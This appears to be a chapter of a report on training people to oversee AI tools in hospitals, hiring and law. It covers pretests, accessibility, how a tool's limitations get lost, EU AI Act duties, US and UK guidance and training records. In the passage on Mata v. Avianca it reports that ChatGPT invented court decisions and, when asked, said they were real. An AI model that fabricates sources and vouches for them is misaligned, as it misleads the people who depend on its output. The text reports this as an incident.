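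A ten-case test will misclassify some people. Suppose anyone who diagnoses at least seven cases correctly takes the version for experienced readers. A physician who would get 80% of such cases right in the long run has a 12% chance of scoring below seven, and one who would get only half right has a 17% chance of scoring seven or more. The trainer should therefore treat the result as a starting point, and move people to the other version if their first practice cases suggest they are in the wrong one.

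Demographic labels such as age are usually worse than a pretest at identifying who needs instruction. Suppose a hospital has 100 older and 100 younger staff, and 40 of the older and 20 of the younger staff need an extra software lesson. If the hospital gives the lesson to all the older staff and none of the younger, 60 people attend unnecessarily and 20 miss a lesson they need, for a total of 80 mistakes. Giving nobody the lesson would result in only 60 mistakes, though missing a necessary lesson may be more serious than attending an unnecessary one. A pretest that misclassified 15% of each group would result in 30.

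In Hossain's survey, students' gender, family background, subject and grades together explained only 6% of the variation in how much they relied on AI. Adding their AI literacy, past use of AI and beliefs about its value raised this to 72%. The 72% is probably too high, because some of the questions about past use nearly repeat the questions about reliance. Hossain also didn't establish that the questions measured the same thing in different groups, and so regards comparisons between groups as exploratory.

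Choosing people for extra training by a label such as age can do further harm when they learn the reason. A nurse who is sent to a remedial course because she is 58 may conclude that her colleagues doubt her judgement, and hesitate to overrule the tool when she is right. Managers may remember the label long after she passes the course. A pretest gives her a specific reason for the extra lesson and a way to show that she no longer needs it.

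Another risk is that making a lesson easier also lowers the standard. A hospital might let staff who struggle with the final test pass with 12 correct answers out of 20 when everyone else needs 16. But a missed bleed is equally dangerous to the patient whoever reads the scan. Staff can prepare for the test in different ways, provided that everyone allowed to discharge patients based on the tool's result has met the same standard. Those who haven't met it can work with a colleague who checks their decisions until they pass.

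Misclassifying a user also affects who is responsible for later mistakes. If the hospital wrongly gave a novice the short version of the training and she then missed an error that the full version covered, the hospital is at least partly responsible, because she did not choose to miss that instruction. The hospital should be able to explain its decision from her results.

### Accessible instruction

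Some changes are justified because a person could not follow the lesson without them. A deaf physician, for example, needs captions because she would otherwise miss what the trainer says, whether or not a trial has found that the training's effect depends on hearing. The content of the lesson and the standard she is held to can stay the same.

Colour is a frequent obstacle. A user who can't distinguish red from green can't read a plain traffic-light rating. The cue in the Lahore trial avoided this problem by also giving the rating as a number. Training software for a blind personnel officer has to work with a screen reader, a program that reads the display aloud. If a dashboard shows an applicant's suitability only as the length of a bar, the officer also needs the figure in text.

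Some training formats exclude people whose difficulties are not obvious beforehand. For example, virtual-reality headsets disoriented many of the drivers in Ebnali's study. People like them could practise the same decisions on an ordinary screen.

A user with limited English may misunderstand the training, or fail a written quiz because she misread the question, even though she understands the tool. The trainer can check by giving her real output and watching whether she accepts or rejects it. Plain wording helps her and many native speakers. A full translation helps less if the tool displays its warnings only in English. She will have to read those warnings at work, so the lesson should teach her the English terms that appear on the screen.

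Extra time on a test is fair if the test is meant to show whether someone can recognise an error and the job also allows that time. For a driver who must take over a car within ten seconds, extra time would make the result misleading. The trainer should instead change the signal or the controls, for instance by replacing a beep with a vibration in the seat, and then apply the usual time limit.

Trainers should ask all users what they need instead of guessing from their age or medical history. Any accommodation trainers provide must also be available at work. If the practice software reads warnings aloud but the hospital's software does not, a user with poor eyesight can pass the course and still miss a real warning.

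## What employers and developers must provide

Only the hospital or the developer can install a screen reader on the hospital's software, retest the tool on a new scanner or give a physician ten more minutes per patient. She also has to rely on them for most of what she learns about the tool.

The developer, the hospital and the physician each know something that the others don't. The developer knows which images it used to train and test the tool, and where the tool failed. The hospital knows which scanners it owns, how busy the nights are and who is on duty to read a scan. The physician knows that her patient fell down the stairs, takes blood thinners and is more confused than an hour ago. The tool receives none of this information about the patient. The physician needs what the developer and the hospital know before she can judge how much weight to give the tool's result.

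### How a limitation gets lost on its way to the user

Suppose the developer tested the tool on images from three scanner models and lists them on page 61 of the manual, with a note that accuracy may be lower on other models. The buyer finds the hospital's scanner on the list and files the manual. Two years later, the radiology department replaces the scanner with a model that is not on the list. Nobody there has seen the manual, because the emergency department bought the tool. The table traces the limitation through this invented case.

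| Stage | What people have at this point | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | Results for three scanner models | How far accuracy falls on other models, which nobody has measured |
| Manual | A list of the models and a general caution | Which errors to expect |
| Purchase | A scanner that is on the list | The need to check again if the scanner changes |
| New scanner | Its price and image quality | The list, which is in another department's files |
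| Training | A slide that puts the tool's accuracy at 94% | The fact that accuracy depends on the scanner |
| Decision | A low probability of bleeding on the screen | Any sign that this scan needs a closer look |

Nobody in this chain concealed anything, but each person shortened the information to suit their own task. Even if the physician had read page 61, it would not have helped her much, because a general caution does not tell her what to do. The hospital had to add its own knowledge. It could have run the first few hundred scans from the new machine through the tool, found that the tool missed many small bleeds, and told physicians to look at every scan from that machine themselves.

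It also needs a named person who keeps the manual and must approve changes to anything the tool depends on. The hospital should also pass information back to the developer. If a physician finds a missed bleed, for example, the hospital should report it, because the developer's other customers may have bought the same scanner.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which calls the developer a "provider", makes parts of this chain legal duties. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the developer to supply instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information". The instructions must include the accuracy the developer found in testing and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also specify what input data the system needs. The list on page 61 would partly meet this duty. But the instructions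 have to be comprehensible "to deployers", so a manual can comply even if physicians on a night shift could not use it.

*Article 14* requires the developer to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest aim, since a lesson on that bias only partly protected Skitka's students. It is also hard to enforce, because an inspector cannot easily establish what an overseer was aware of. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Context includes workload, such as how many patients the physician sees in an hour, which the hospital decides.

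*Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties as a deployer. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training are separate items on this list, so a certificate of attendance alone should not be enough. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. However, the article sets no minimum time per case and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

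These three articles apply only to high-risk systems. Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to every developer and deployer, including a small firm whose staff use a chatbot. The original version, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required them to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". In July 2026 the European Union replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". The new text adds that nobody has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

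*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, explains that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), reports that the Commission wanted to remove the direct duty altogether, but that the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in the weaker form.

The first version also required effort rather than a guaranteed result, but it gave a regulator a reason to ask whether staff knew enough. Under the new version, a regulator can mainly ask whether the organisation did something suitable, so a course could pass even if nobody learned anything from it. The organisation must still take account of people's knowledge and experience, and of the context in which they will use the system, so it would have trouble defending one general webinar for both its radiologists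 and its billing staff.

| Provision | Who has the duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Developers and deployers of any AI system | Since 2 February 2025, in the weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 13, instructions for use | Developers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14, design for oversight | Developers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
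| Article 26, competent and trained overseers | Deployers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, including software that ranks job applicants. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would normally include a medical tool that reads head scans. Until then, the weakened Article 4 is the only one of these four provisions in force.

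Some systems may remain exempt from the other three for much longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital that buys the head-scan tool in 2026 might therefore never have to comply with Article 26 when using it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

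The amending law also covers general-purpose tools put to a high-risk use. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants can legally become the system's provider. The original developer must then tell the employer about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer still has a provider's duties but has no right to this information from the developer.

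General rules on negligence apply regardless of the Act's timetable. In *AI literacy*, the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it results in harm. A hospital that ran an ineffective course might therefore comply with Article 4 and still lose a negligence case.

### American and British guidance

The US Department of Labor's AI literacy framework of February 2026 is voluntary. Its five content areas are how AI works, what to use it for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly. It also has seven principles for teaching this content, including hands-on practice and lessons tied to the learner's job. The evidence from the French school workshop, where pupils practised a procedure, supports these two principles better than it supports lectures. But the framework is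 for workers in general, so it cannot replace onboarding for a particular system.

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget gave US federal agencies more specific instructions. Memorandum M-25-21 required them to make sure that people who operate high-impact AI have enough training to interpret its output and act on it. High-impact AI is AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The training had to be periodic and specific to the system, and human oversight was a separate requirement. This is close to Article 26, but it binds only government agencies.

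The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, wrote guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on explaining decisions made with AI. Part of it is about training "implementers", the staff who use a system's results to make decisions about people. Their training should include the basics of machine learning, its limitations, and the risks and benefits of using it to support a decision. It should also cover the biases of trusting the system too much and trusting it too little. Article 14 mentions only the first. The British guidance is better here, since many of the courses and warnings that made people more suspicious of AI also led them to reject good advice from it.

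### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have held individual lawyers responsible for citing decisions that a chatbot invented. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and a colleague signed the brief without checking the citations. The airline's lawyers could not find several of the cases, so the judge ordered the colleague to file copies. He filed what looked like the text of the decisions, which the first lawyer had also got from ChatGPT. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and accepted its answer that they were. He told the court he had not realised it could make cases up.

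The judge fined both lawyers and their firm, partly because they had stood by the citations after others questioned them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for research. But under US federal rules, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and the rules make no exception for research done with AI.

This strict approach is fair because lawyers can usually have both knowledge and control. A few minutes in a legal database will normally show whether a cited decision exists, and no lawyer has to file a brief before searching. A physician with a full waiting room and a scan she cannot read well has much less knowledge and control. Even in the New York case, the employer had made checking harder, because the firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal decisions.

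The judge did not order the lawyers to take a course, because their firm had already arranged one. Other judges have since ordered training as part of a sanction. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the AI tools they use can and cannot do, and that managers should set policies and make sure their staff are trained. The opinion interprets model rules, and each state decides what binds its own lawyers.

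In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales put more of the burden on employers. It said that written guidance was insufficient by itself, called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and said it would ask in later cases of this kind whether they had. Lawyers have continued to file invented citations despite years of publicity. This suggests that firms need a procedure that requires someone to look up every citation, though it doesn't prove that warnings are useless, because far more lawyers now use AI.

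### Time, authority and an agreed standard

Training can improve a physician's judgement only on the scans she opens and only if she can act on what she sees. If errors are equally common among the scans she opens and those she doesn't, the share of the tool's errors that she corrects is

share opened × share recognised when opened × share she can act on

Suppose she has time to open 30% of scans, recognises half of the errors on them and can always act on those she recognises. She would then correct 15% of all errors. The table uses invented figures to show how much training and extra time would each add.

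| | Scans opened | Errors recognised | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| With training | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| With more time | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| With both | 60% | 80% | 48% |

In this example, doubling her time has a larger effect than a very successful course, and the course has twice the effect once she has the time. Authority matters in the same way. If she can overrule the tool only when a senior colleague is available, which is the case for half of her shifts, the 48% falls to 24%. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter, who describes the ability to intervene or overrule as oversight at its most basic and warns that too many people regard oversight as a panacea.

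Time and authority may still not be enough. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course in Germany for three months. An AI assistant helped the course's 159 students with their exercises. The tutors, who all knew the subject well enough to teach it, read anonymised records of these conversations in addition to teaching, and commented on at least five a week.

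The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they worked. But they complained that the task was repetitive, that they could not see whether their comments changed anything and that nobody had told them how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Another called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Only one tutor's ratings of their own mastery rose between the fifth and ninth weeks.

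In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues changed the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other and message a student whom the assistant had misled. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints. Most tutors then felt more capable, and one said that messaging students gave her "more authority". But the researchers revised the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered.

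The study involved only eight people and low stakes, so it cannot show how common these problems are. It also did not test training or count the errors that tutors missed. It does reveal a problem that training could not have solved, because a trainer cannot teach tutors to recognise a hint that gives too much away until the teaching staff have decided how much a hint may reveal. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody in charge has to make that decision and answer for it. Otherwise, the decision falls to whichever tutor opens the conversation.

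They also warn deployers against making the work more interesting by encouraging overseers to learn from the assistant's answers, as some tutors enjoyed doing. The more an overseer's ideas come from the system, the less able she is to judge it independently.

### What a training record should show

Critics can fairly say that training records mainly protect the organisation. After an accident, such a record can help turn the physician into the moral crumple zone that Elish described. The Bundesnetzagentur does not require certificates, but it recommends good records because they let an organisation "prove at any time" that it has complied. It suggests recording the type of training, its content and length, and who took part. The European Commission had also expected organisations to document their measures under the first version of Article 4, according to the National Law Review.

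One response is to demand more of the organisation and less of the individual. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposal by a researcher named Green to move from human to institutional oversight. An organisation would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, and the decision would go through democratic review. A hospital could no longer defend a poor tool on the grounds that a trained physician oversees it. However, someone would still have to decide about each patient and would need training.

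Abolishing records would also hurt the people the critics want to protect. If the hospital never told the physician about the new scanner, her best evidence is a record of what it taught her. Records also let a hospital see who has not been trained since the last update. It would be better to require records but change what goes into them. The two example records below are invented.

| | Record of attendance | Record of competence |
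|---|---|---|
| Subject | "AI in emergency medicine", two hours | Version 3.2 of the head-scan tool, with scans from the new scanner |
| Result | 9 out of 10 in a quiz | Accepted 34 of 40 correct results and rejected 15 of 20 wrong ones |
| Expiry | None | Next change to the tool or scanner, or after 12 months |
| Authority | Not recorded | May overrule the tool and call a radiologist at any hour |
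| Working conditions | Not recorded | 15 scans per shift, with an hour set aside to read them |
| Later practice | Not recorded | Planted errors caught, correct results rejected, and faults reported with the hospital's reply |

The entries on authority and working conditions allow the record to protect the physician as well as the hospital. If she had 30 scans and no spare hour, the record is evidence against her employer. Hospitals may not volunteer such information, which is a reason for regulators to require it. The Bundesnetzagentur already recommends that organisations regularly evaluate whether their training has met its objectives, so asking for the results would be a small step.

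Competence records cost more than a sign-in sheet. A firm of five people that uses a chatbot to draft letters cannot reasonably build a test of 60 cases, so the objection about burdens on small organisations is strong there. It is much weaker for a hospital, where the same test can serve every physician who uses the tool and a missed error can kill someone.

As with planted errors, 20 wrong results are too few to rank individual physicians, and people tend to be more alert in a test than at the end of a shift. The hospital should therefore use the test results mainly to decide who needs more practice and whether the course works for the group. It should also give each physician a copy of her record, because she may need it after she has left and the hospital has replaced the tool.
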